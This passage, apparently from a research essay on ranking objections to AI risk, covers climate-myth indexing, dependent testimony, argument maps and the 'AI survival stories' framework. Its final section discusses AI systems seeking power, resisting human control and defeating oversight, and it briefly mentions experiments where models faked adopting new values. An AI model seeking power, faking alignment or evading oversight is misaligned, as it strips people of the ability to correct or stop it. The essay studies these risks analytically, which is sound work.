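The bottom of the list suggests that the order depends heavily on when the site did its indexing. Entries 200 to 252 run alphabetically, from a claim about a scientist named Akasofu to one about waste from wind turbines. Most likely, they have the same count, perhaps zero, and the software sorts ties by name. Of these 53 entries, 33 are about solar power, wind power or electric vehicles. *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions* (Cook, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site adapted the same number of rebuttals from a centre for climate law at Columbia University.

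"2009-2010 winter saw record cold spells" is in 55th place. People today are unlikely to bring up that winter more often than they complain about noisy wind turbines, which are in 249th place. The likely reason for the ranking is that Cook indexed many articles around 2010 and the site added the wind entries after indexing had slowed. Cook and colleagues report that climate misinformation is shifting from the science towards the solutions. Anyone who used the ranking to prepare for a public meeting about a wind farm would prepare the wrong answers.

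Selective indexing can distort a ranking even when all the entries are equally old. If an indexer finds 80 per cent of the articles that contain one objection and 20 per cent of those that contain another, the second must appear in four times as many articles to rank equally. Reader submissions help only if readers notice different objections from the indexer.

The ranking also depends on whether copies count. Suppose one objection appears in ten original articles and 90 copies of one of them, while another appears in 30 articles by different people. The first objection leads by 100 to 30 if the indexer counts every article, but trails by 10 to 30 if the indexer leaves out copies. Cook's rule of indexing only the original suits someone who wants to know how many people thought of an objection. A speaker might prefer the count that includes copies, because an audience is more likely to have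 seen an article with 90 copies. A catalogue could print both counts.

The ranks also depend on how finely the list divides objections. "There is no consensus" ranks fourth, while eight related entries, including "500 scientists refute the consensus" and "Over 31,000 scientists signed the OISM Petition Project", rank between 77th and 181st. In their study of the rebuttals, Cook and colleagues used the same pair of survey statements for all nine entries. Merging them might move the consensus objection up the list, but adding the nine counts would not give the new total, because one article may contain several of these objections.

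Ranking by frequency places strong but unusual objections low on the list, whatever the indexer does. The "infrared iris" hypothesis proposed an effect that would reduce global warming, and a large effect would have mattered a great deal. Later research found that the effect is much smaller than first proposed, if it exists at all, and may add slightly to the warming. The hypothesis ranks 107th, far below "It's freaking cold!" at 23rd and "Mars is warming" at 28th. This does little harm on a site about claims that scientists have mostly refuted, but a catalogue of unresolved AI objections could end up placing the most important one far down the list.

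### Who reads the rebuttals

Between November 2021 and July 2025, the site invited 858,016 visitors to take part in research. All of them had reached a rebuttal through a Google search. Those who agreed rated one statement about climate change on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The software picked the statement at random from two relevant to the page, one true and one false. Those who then scrolled to the end of the rebuttal rated the same statement again. In all, 13,432 people gave a first rating, and 6,261, about 0.7 per cent of those invited, gave a second.

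Agreement with the false statements fell, as the site's team had hoped, but so did agreement with the true statements. Overall accuracy rose so little that a change at least that large would occur by chance about half the time even if the rebuttals did nothing (p = 0.49). Cook and colleagues argue that readers still became better at telling facts from myths, because belief in myths fell further than belief in facts, but this is weak evidence because the change in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

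The readers who started with the least accurate views improved the most. Among those whose first rating was on the inaccurate half of the scale, 7.2 per cent moved to the accurate half. The study had no control group, such as visitors given an unrelated page to read, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the rebuttals. People who give an extreme or careless first answer tend to give a more moderate second one, whatever they read in between, and those who start at the accurate end of the scale can't improve. The correlation between starting accuracy and improvement was also small, at −0.1, although the paper calls it strong.

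All six authors belong to the site's team, which is a reason for caution, but they reported the unwelcome results plainly and published their data. They also examined why some rebuttals did better than others. Among the 20 rebuttals with the most data, the three best clearly explained a fact that could replace the myth, and the three worst did not. One of the three worst answered "It's cooling", the fifth most popular objection on the list, so an objection's popularity didn't guarantee a good rebuttal. The authors also recommend explaining the fallacy behind each myth, but of the six rebuttals they examined closely, only the one about cooling did so explicitly. Six rebuttals are too few to show whether explaining the fallacy helps.

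Visitors to the page on "CO2 was higher in the past" rated a statement about whether greenhouse gases affect the Earth's temperature, which is slightly different from measuring whether they had dropped the objection. Carbon dioxide levels were much higher in the distant past, when the sun was cooler, so a successful rebuttal would leave readers believing the objection's premise while rejecting the conclusion people draw from it. A test for AI objections could have readers rate the premise and the conclusion separately.

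About two-thirds of participants already had accurate views on the objections they were reading about, and 46 per cent gave the most accurate answer possible before reading anything. Cook and colleagues suggest that many visitors come for help in answering other people, but they collected no data on why people came. If they are right, the site may reach sceptics indirectly, through relatives and colleagues who have read it. That would justify ranking objections by how often visitors come across them, which may differ from how often they appear in articles.

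If those who completed the survey resembled everyone who saw the invitation, the remaining third would represent more than 280,000 visitors who arrived with inaccurate views. But very few people accepted the invitation, and more than half of those who started the survey did not finish. The median time on the page was one minute, so many of those who finished must have skimmed.

### When a second voice adds nothing

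Even an accurate count doesn't show whether an objection is sound, because the people who raise it may have taken it from one another. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether counting the other experts on each side helps a layperson choose between two who disagree. In one of his examples, a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

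Goldman showed why with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that a critic named Priya is twice as likely to raise a certain objection if it is sound, so that hearing it from her doubles the odds. If a second critic, Tom, then agrees with her, the odds change again by this ratio:

P(Tom agrees, given that Priya objects and the objection is sound) ÷ P(Tom agrees, given that Priya objects and the objection is unsound)

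If Tom repeats everything Priya says, both probabilities are 1, and his agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if he repeats only 40 per cent of what she says, as long as he is equally likely to repeat her whether she is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if Tom would repeat 80 per cent of her sound objections and only 40 per cent of her unsound ones, the ratio is 2, and the two critics together multiply the odds by four.

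Tom could become more discriminating by reaching the objection without Priya, or by looking for faults in her reasons that she had missed and agreeing only if he found none. A source that cites another may therefore still add evidence, because the person who wrote it may have checked the reasoning.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat opinions as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same person or group, even if they never influence each other directly. Goldman's assumption seems safer for AI objections, because many critics have read the same few books and essays. Forecasters who defer to their peers don't give independent opinions either.

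### Followers who choose well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejected Goldman's principle and gave a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He pointed out that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. In an example that Alves and Posselt discuss in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, sensible people rely on a meteorologist because they know her forecasts are usually right. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists, so their agreement is some evidence for her forecast. Coady still thought there was something important in Goldman's principle, which he explained using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people set aside their own evidence and copy those who chose before them.

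Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, also argued that dependent agreement can count. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer to a question, while Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's work first, or had good reason to think her reliable, his agreement seems to count for something. If he copied blindly, it counts for nothing, but Lackey attributed this to his irrationality rather than to his dependence on Beth.

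How much Chad's checking adds depends on how well he does it. Suppose Beth gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. They will agree on the 80 per cent she gets right and on half of the 20 per cent she gets wrong, so an answer they share is right 80 times in 90, or about 89 per cent of the time. If Chad had instead answered the questions on his own, and been as accurate as Beth, an answer they shared would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. His checking is useful, but less useful than a fresh attempt.

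Barnett accepts most of Lackey's examples but explains them differently. He says one person's belief depends completely on another's if somebody who knew the second belief, and how both people work, could have predicted the first with certainty. If Chad sometimes changes the answers he copies, nobody can be sure in advance that he will agree with Beth, so his agreement is informative. If we already know that he has vetted Beth and will copy her, the vetting is evidence that she is reliable, but the copying adds nothing. We would have just as much reason to trust her answer if he missed the exam.

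I think this account is the most useful for a cataloguer, because it also covers people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, who judges it from head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the two answers are equally likely to be right, because the millions share a method and so count as one opinion. In the same way, a thousand critics who each apply the rule that past predictions of technological doom were wrong count as one opinion, even if each of them thought of the rule alone.

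However, independence isn't enough to make a group reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises a formal proof that agreement among more independent experts is a better guide to the truth. Experts who influence one another will agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on true claims or false ones, and probability theory alone doesn't determine which. The proof works only because it assumes that influence doesn't make experts agree more often on true claims. Wright thinks independence is valuable because, in practice, experts who think for themselves and know different things are more likely to spot one another's mistakes. Three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve may reach their conclusions separately and still overlook something a sociologist would notice.

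### Fifty sources that count for fewer than five

A standard formula turns a number of related sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance *v*, and that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

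effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Fifty sources with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 50 ÷ 10.8, or about 4.6 independent sources, so six independent sources would provide more information. Adding further sources barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here.

| Correlation | 10 sources | 50 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
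| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each source is weak evidence, so that people are only 1.2 times as likely to raise an objection when it is sound, 50 independent objectors multiply the odds that it is sound by about 9,100. Treating the 50 as 4.6 independent objectors, which is only a rough approximation, gives a multiplier of about 2.3, still more than the 1.2 from one objector. Jaksland, who applied theorems about jury votes to disagreement between equally capable people, likewise found that a group does better than its average member as long as the dependence between members is moderate.

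The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. Two people who work separately and are each right five times in six will agree on about 72 per cent of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. Treating that agreement as dependence would penalise them for being reliable. The formula also assumes that all the sources are equally good and that every pair is equally correlated. It was designed for averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for objections, which people either raise or don't.

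Real copying tends to be uneven. Imagine that 41 of 50 critics repeat one podcast word for word and the other nine work independently. There are then ten separate sources, but the average correlation between pairs is about 0.67, and the formula gives an effective number of only 1.5. This is low because the formula describes a simple average, in which the podcast gets 41 of the 50 votes. A cataloguer who can identify the copies should therefore count them once, and keep the formula for dependence that is harder to trace. Cook's rule about copied posts counts exact copies once, which treats them as perfectly correlated, but it treats everything else as independent.

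### Estimating the correlation

The most direct way to estimate *r* is to check whether the same critics tended to make the same mistakes on questions that now have answers, such as forecasts about AI they made five years ago. If their errors correlated at 0.2, a researcher could use that as a starting value for their objections, although people may share blind spots about superhuman AI that they don't share about next year's models. Most critics have never made such forecasts, so a cataloguer will usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

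Citations are the easiest evidence of borrowing to use, but people often forget where they first heard an objection, and some cite a source only after checking it carefully. Shared wording can reveal unacknowledged borrowing. An odd example or unusual mistake that appears in two essays is much better evidence than a common phrase like "just unplug it", which anyone might think of.

Dates show who could have copied whom. If an objection is rare until a popular book comes out and then appears everywhere, the book probably caused much of the increase. But a news event can also lead many people to think of the same objection independently, so the cataloguer should check whether the people raising it also use the book's examples. Shared training is harder to measure than copying and may matter more. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed answered in private, so they were unlikely to copy one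 another during the study, but they had learned from a similar literature and may well have had the same gaps in their knowledge.

None of these clues gives a precise correlation, so it would be more honest to try a range of values and see whether the ranking changes. If 50 related sources raise one objection and six independent sources raise another, the second has the higher effective number whenever the correlation among the 50 is above about 0.15. To rank these two objections, the cataloguer only needs to know whether the correlation is above or below that threshold.

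## The argument map of "Can computers think?"

An argument map is a diagram in which each box contains an argument and each line shows that one argument supports or attacks another. It can record the answers to an objection, whereas a count of objectors, even one that allows for copying, doesn't show whether anyone has answered the objection or whether the answer was any good. The political scientist Robert Horn led a team that mapped the whole debate over whether machines can think, starting from Turing's 1950 paper.

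### Turing's objections

Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He then replied to nine objections. Three were that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in, and that theorems of mathematical logic limit what any machine can do. The other six concerned consciousness, the many things machines supposedly could never do, Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do, the continuous workings of the nervous system, the lack of rules covering everything people do, and extra-sensory perception.

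Turing took some of these more seriously than others. He thought people who found the idea of thinking machines too dreadful needed consolation more than refutation, but that nobody should dismiss the mathematical objection lightly. He also noticed that some objections overlapped. He suspected that critics who said a machine could never be kind or enjoy strawberries and cream were often raising a disguised form of the objection about consciousness.

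Turing's discussion of Lovelace's objection goes through several rounds. One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he was careless in working out what they would do. He expected a critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. Turing said that this led back to the argument from consciousness, and added that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity. In a list, all of this would appear under "Lady Lovelace's objection", and readers would miss both the critic's rejoinder and the connection with consciousness.

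### How the team chose arguments

Yoshimi, who worked on the project from 1992 to 1997, described it in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004). The team read more than 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors. They sorted the arguments into 77 regions, each about a question such as "Can Computers Be Creative?", and printed the result on seven wall charts.

Horn, Yoshimi and Deering (1997) counted almost 600 claims on six charts in their interim report, *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate*. The final total was about a third higher. A seventh chart may explain some of the increase, but the team was evidently still finding new arguments late in the project, and neither account reports a test for saturation.

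The team that made the map published its selection rules, unlike most compilers of objections to AI risk. Horn (1998) listed the eleven rules in the talk *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*. The team accepted only published arguments that bore on whether machines can think, and left out asides, nitpicking, personal attacks and the most daunting technical work. When several authors made similar arguments, it used the earliest or best-known version, unless the versions differed enough to need separate boxes. It also included a few outrageous or funny arguments to liven things up.

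Some of these rules would exclude useful material from a catalogue of objections to AI risk. Horn excluded e-mails, newsgroup posts and conversations, so a cataloguer who followed him would have to leave out Gates's interviews and probably most of LessWrong. He also excluded tentative arguments, reasoning that mapmakers rarely draw a lake that "may exist". Many of the best objections to the core argument, including several of Grace's, are tentative.

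### What the boxes and lines mean

An article usually makes several arguments, so the team gave each argument its own box. They first called these units "moves" and later "claims", after the short summary in each box. Some boxes, called focus boxes, state a position that many people attack but few have defended in print. Others carry the label "anticipated by", meaning an author raised the objection to answer it. That label would be useful for AI risk too, since nearly every objection in MIRI's supplement would need it.

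Yoshimi defined a dispute by three conditions:

1. The conclusion of the later argument negates some statement in the earlier one.
2. The later argument is relevant to the earlier one.
3. The author of the later argument intends it as an attack on the earlier one.

To check relevance, a mapmaker turns the earlier claim into a question and asks whether the later argument tries to answer it. Suppose someone argues that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The question is then whether computers that pass the test can think. A critic who replies that computers can't think because they can't be creative hasn't addressed that question, so the reply belongs elsewhere on the map, as an attack on the general claim that machines can think.

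Yoshimi considered the three conditions strong evidence of a dispute, but not proof. An author could unknowingly repeat someone else's published argument and believe that the two were in conflict. Undercutting objections needn't negate anything the earlier author wrote, so they meet the first condition only if the mapmaker writes out the unstated assumption that the premises are good enough reasons for the conclusion.

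Support lines can mean three things. A program that draws analogies gives logical support to the claim that computers can understand analogies. A more specific version of a claim can also support it, as when the claim that one particular kind of computer can think supports the claim that machines can think. Martin Heidegger's philosophy gives contextual support to Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of AI, because Dreyfus drew on it. Contextual support is little evidence of whether Dreyfus was right, but a cataloguer could use it to estimate how independent sources are of each other.

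### Objection, reply and counter-reply

A thread is a chain of arguments in which each disputes the one before. One thread in the finished map, *Can Computers Think?* (1998), begins with the claim that the brain is a thinking machine that processes information much as a computer does.

The philosopher John Searle objects that nothing is intrinsically a digital computer. People ascribe computation to physical systems, and they could ascribe it to any system that is complex enough. Even a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them could match the steps of a computer program.

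The philosopher Jack Copeland replies that matching a program's steps on one occasion isn't the same as running the program. If somebody had typed something else into WordStar, an early word processor, the program would have behaved differently, but the wall's molecules wouldn't have changed to match, because nobody built the wall to run WordStar.

Searle counters that if computation exists only relative to an observer, the brain isn't intrinsically a computer, whether or not a wall can run WordStar. This part of the map contains no further reply to him.

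A list that gives one reply to each objection would end with Copeland's reply, and readers might think that he had refuted Searle. The map shows that Searle has a version of the objection that survives even if Copeland is right about walls. Anyone defending the opening claim therefore has the harder task of explaining why a brain computes regardless of who is observing it. MIRI's supplement has the same limitation as the list, because it has no place for a sceptic's answer to MIRI.

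In this thread, the map dates Copeland's argument to 1993 and Searle's counter-reply to 1992, so Searle can't have been answering Copeland's publication. The mapmakers seem to have used an earlier passage to answer a later criticism. This helps readers see how the arguments fit together, but it fits poorly with Yoshimi's condition about intention and could give the false impression that Searle had read Copeland and kept his view.

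In another thread from the same part of the map, the physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain may not be computable, because consciousness might depend on quantum effects that no computer can calculate. The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that Penrose hasn't explained how quantum effects could influence consciousness and has in effect assumed a miracle. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, replies that such effects average out before they can influence thought. Stanovich's reply undercuts Penrose's argument, while Simon's is a reason to think that its conclusion is false. Supplying the missing explanation would answer Stanovich, but it would answer Simon only if it also showed that the effects don't average out. Giving each reply its own box makes this difference clear, which a single entry saying "critics disagree" would not do.

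Yoshimi found that most threads have fewer than five or six arguments. People drift onto new topics, and under the interrogative test, a point on a new topic starts another thread.

### Unanswered is not the same as settled

Yoshimi called the last argument in a thread the final say at a given time. An argument can come last without having won, as the map's treatment of Turing's "disabilities" shows. This part of *Can Computers Think?* has ten boxes, all based on Turing's paper. Five contain objections that he anticipated, such as that computers can't make mistakes or think about themselves. The other five contain his replies, which always come last because this part includes no responses from anyone else.

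Turing did not win all five arguments in 1950. A note beside the boxes says that much of the debate on the other charts is also about things machines supposedly can't do, such as being creative or conscious. Later critics took up the same theme there. A reply can therefore go unanswered because it is decisive, because nobody thought it worth answering, or because critics continued the argument elsewhere on the map. An objection may also be sound even if it has a reply, because the reply may be bad.

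The opening claim has a similar problem. The map credits Turing with the answer "Yes, machines can (or will be able to) think". Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed replacing it with a question about the imitation game, his name for the Turing test. He predicted how people would talk by 2000. The mapmakers needed a clear claim to which they could attach hundreds of arguments, but the one they wrote is blunter than Turing's view.

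### Why a map doesn't rank

The mapmakers tried not to take sides. Horn recalled that many scholars who saw the maps asked, "So, what's the answer?" He wanted readers to weigh the arguments for themselves, like a jury.

The map can't show how often people raise an objection, because the team removed repetition. An argument gets one box whether one philosopher or fifty made it. Yoshimi acknowledged that redundant arguments are common and effective in live debate, so a speaker would want to know about them.

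He suggested measurements a mapmaker could take instead. One is "spread", the number of arguments that directly dispute a given argument, which he considered a rough measure of influence. But influence is different from strength. An objection may attract twenty replies because it challenges a whole research programme, or because it contains an obvious mistake. Spread also depends on which authors were paying attention. Ranking objections by the length of their threads would be no better, because a thread may be long only because two people kept publishing replies to each other.

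### Two consistent outcomes

A computer can go a little further by working out which arguments in a map a person could accept together. In the formal theory of argumentation, each such set is called an extension. Under one common definition, a set of arguments is an extension if it meets three conditions:

- No argument in the set attacks another.
- If an outside argument attacks a member of the set, some member attacks that argument in return.
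- Adding any other argument would break one of these conditions.

If A and B attack each other and there are no other arguments, there are two extensions, one containing A and one containing B. If someone adds an argument C that attacks B and that nothing attacks, the only extension contains A and C.

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping debates, applies this kind of evaluation to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for a singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence. Chalmers reasoned that AI would lead to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and that AI+ would lead to something far more intelligent than itself. This last claim, the amplification premise, matters for step 3 of the core argument, that AI systems will be highly competent.

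The premise has four possible "defeaters", or reasons it might fail. AI+ systems might not be motivated to build better ones, the returns from greater intelligence might diminish, people might prevent further progress, or resources might run out. If the premise and the defeaters attack each other on equal terms, there are two consistent extensions. In one, all four defeaters stand and the premise fails, and in the other the reverse is true. The evaluation gives no reason to prefer either.

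Chalmers answers all four defeaters. He argues that AI+ systems would greatly value creating better AI, that prevention is unlikely to last, and that resources will probably be sufficient. He answers diminishing returns with the proportionality thesis, roughly that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Adding these answers leaves only one extension, which includes the premise.

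A critic can then attack the proportionality thesis with the "complexity brake", the idea that intelligence becomes harder to improve as researchers discover how complicated it is. According to *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, this attack reverses the result, and the premise fails in the only extension. If Chalmers replies that the proportionality thesis also defeats the complexity brake, the two attack each other and the deadlock returns.

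The reversal depends on how the mapmaker encoded the argument. Under the definition above, the premise could still attack the diminishing-returns defeater in return, which would give a tie. A clear defeat requires an addition, such as a rule that the premise fails whenever the proportionality thesis does. That may be a fair reading of Chalmers, but two mapmakers who agreed about every argument could still get different results by encoding them differently.

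Formal evaluation also treats the four defeaters equally, so the tie returns if any one of them is left unanswered. Someone might reasonably think diminishing returns far more likely than a shortage of resources, but the evaluation cannot include that opinion without probabilities. It can still locate a possible crux. Once Chalmers has answered the other defeaters, the result depends on the proportionality thesis and the complexity brake, so more research would help there.

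The exercise handles undercutting objections better than Yoshimi's definition does, because its format gives each inference its own node. A critic can therefore attack an inference without denying any premise. The exercise records an objection by Müller and Cannon this way, because they say the argument for existential risk is invalid. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, recommends this format as a common language for different models of argument. Dstl also warns that mathematical models are easy for computers to process but "don't really represent the way people argue".

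### Alexander's case against mapping

The blogger Scott Alexander has turned down many grant applications from people who want to map arguments or improve debate. He explained why in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) released as a reading on May 20.

Alexander's best argument is about weighing. Suppose a map contains the claim "lockdowns hurt the economy", with an arrow to "lockdowns are bad". Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish that lockdowns are bad until somebody estimates how large the damage is, compares it with the benefits of a particular lockdown, and decides how to value one person's welfare against another's. Someone who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds may not care about the comparison. Adding boxes for all this complicates the map, and he thinks it still encourages people to look for one broken link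 when they should be judging how probable the conclusion is.

He also thinks that arguments seldom depend on false facts or named fallacies, and that people shown to be wrong about a fact usually carry on with other reasons. His example is a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theoretical arguments and assume that "things rarely change very rapidly". An argument map would not expose a mistake by either group.

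His remaining objections are practical. Hardly anyone wants to argue more carefully online, so an app for it will struggle to find users. People have also argued for two thousand years without adopting such a tool.

### Joyce's reply

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, she agreed that an app to settle online fights would fail. She disclosed that she had the AI model Claude rewrite her reply in Alexander's style. Her main point is that a map is for surveying a debate, and the people who need a survey are mostly not the ones arguing. She compared it to a trial record, which is for judges, juries and law students more than for the lawyers who argued the case.

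She answered that the questions Alexander raised in the lockdown example are exactly what a map should contain. Each estimate, comparison and moral principle gets its own box, with its own evidence and objections. Her organisation uses more than 20 kinds of relation between boxes, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so it doesn't have to treat every argument as a chain of certain deductions. She also rejected Alexander's suggestion that maps mainly help people with poor working memory, because nobody can hold a thousand connected arguments in their head.

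She pointed to Thomas Aquinas as a precedent, since he set out his *Summa Theologica* as objections and replies. Organising objections therefore has a long and successful history, though Aquinas did it in prose and decided which side was right.

Joyce conceded that disagreements are often about frames, not facts, and that the cruxes of real debates usually concern how to weigh different kinds of evidence. These concessions grant most of Alexander's best argument. If someone mapped the disagreement from Alexander's AI panel, the theoretical argument and the assumption of slow change would attack each other, and formal evaluation would return two extensions. The map would correctly show where the two groups disagree, but it wouldn't help either group decide whether to change its mind.

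For a catalogue of objections, though, Joyce has the better case. A cataloguer can work without getting two hostile people to log in to an app, and newcomers to AI risk need to know that the off-switch objection has a reply, which critics have disputed. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to use the map as the ranking.

### Costs and evidence of use

Surveys on this scale take a lot of work. The Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references. It took about 8,000 hours, or roughly 80 minutes per item, and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. Joyce says her organisation now uses AI to build maps ten times as large. Language models can reduce the amount of reading, but people still need to check whether each reply is relevant to the argument it targets.

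Maps also go out of date. Horn's team printed its charts on paper, so nobody could add later arguments. In 2007, DebateGraph's *Can computers think?* announced an online version that anyone could edit. One early commenter, a follower of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, said that virtually all the boxes seemed confused. DebateGraph replied that the confusion might lie in the debate or in the map, and that readers could now correct either. But open editing doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend years making corrections.

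There is some evidence that people want these maps. A graduate student told Horn's team that the maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of study. Saygin (2001), who reviewed them in *Minds and Machines* (*Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*), noted how hard it was for students and even experienced researchers to find out who had said what to whom. Joyce's list of users includes a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator, more than thirty university students, and OpenAI's policy team. But these are testimonials and requests for work, and none of them shows that people with a map made better decisions than people with an ordinary briefing.

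The evidence from teaching is stronger, though it comes from students who were learning to analyse arguments by mapping them, rather than consulting a finished survey of hundreds. Twardy reported in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that students taught with computer-based argument mapping improved their critical thinking more than three times as much as students taught by other methods. The people who build a map of objections to AI risk may therefore learn more from it than the people who read it. A team with little money could start by mapping only the replies and counter-replies to its ten or twenty highest-ranked objections, where missing a rejoinder would do the most damage.

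## Sorting objections by the premise they deny

An argument map doesn't show which objections would change the conclusion most. One way to find out is to sort objections by the premise they deny, then calculate what happens to the conclusion if they succeed. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, did this with a shorter version of the core argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
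2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider the next few thousand years, and this time frame matters a great deal.

If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. A survival story is a way for that to happen, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss four:

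- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The first two stories deny premise 1 and the others deny premise 2. The LessWrong taxonomy has similar branches, but Cappelen and colleagues also give each story a probability.

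### What each story has to overcome

Some critics argue for a technical plateau on the grounds that intelligence is a bundle of abilities with no common scale, so "superintelligence" may not mean anything. Others say that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written training data. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI systems could speed up their own improvement, and that millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They also note that language models have improved predictably with more computing power, and that a data shortage might delay progress for decades but probably not for millennia. That last answer won't satisfy a reader asking about risk this century, because a delay of several decades would matter a great deal over that period.

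A cultural plateau would require a ban that lasted for thousands of years. Governments don't agree that AI is an existential threat, developers have strong reasons to continue, and anyone who stops alone falls behind rivals. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade people, but small accidents may not be alarming enough and large ones are less likely. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, would rely instead on unrest over lost jobs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that such unrest has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, and that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy.

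Alignment doesn't require AI systems to be moral saints, and humanity could survive if they cared only about obscure mathematics. However, companies will want AI workers that help them defeat competitors, and if an AI did ignore people, developers would build a more useful one. Most goals also require scarce resources, and a system may resist human control whatever its goals are. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers, will be enough to align AI.

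Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that these difficulties don't show that AI would destroy humanity. Nation-states also have conflicting goals, but anyone who predicted that they would destroy humanity would have to explain how. An AI may want some power as a means to its goals, just as a father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that the benefits of more power always outweigh the drawbacks. The argument needs a much stronger premise, that for many plausible goals an AI's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are comparably strong, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AI. They also cite newer experiments in which AI models pretended to have adopted new values, but they concede that the strength of the argument about power is still under investigation.

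The objection "We can always turn it off" belongs under oversight, along with lie detectors for AI and human approval of dangerous actions. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every such measure depends on something fallible, such as an operator or a switch, and that small risks accumulate. Suppose oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year. The chance of at least one failure is about 7 per cent over 75 years and 86 per cent over 2,000. A catalogue that weighs objections therefore has to state the period each claim covers, because an off switch could be a strong objection to the claim that AI will destroy humanity this century and a weak one to the claim that it will do so eventually.

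### Calculating the weight

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of safety, any one of which is enough. This is a "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. The risk is the chance that all four layers fail:

risk = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier layers have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. An objection that raises one layer's chance to 70 per cent lowers the risk to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.75 per cent.

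More generally, an objection that raises one layer's chance of holding from *p* to *q*, and leaves the others alone, multiplies the risk by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). This factor doesn't depend on the other layers, so two people who disagree completely about a cultural plateau can still agree that an objection about alignment cuts the risk by 40 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues don't draw this consequence, but it is probably the most useful one for ranking objections.

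They do give the results for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau holds | Cultural plateau holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

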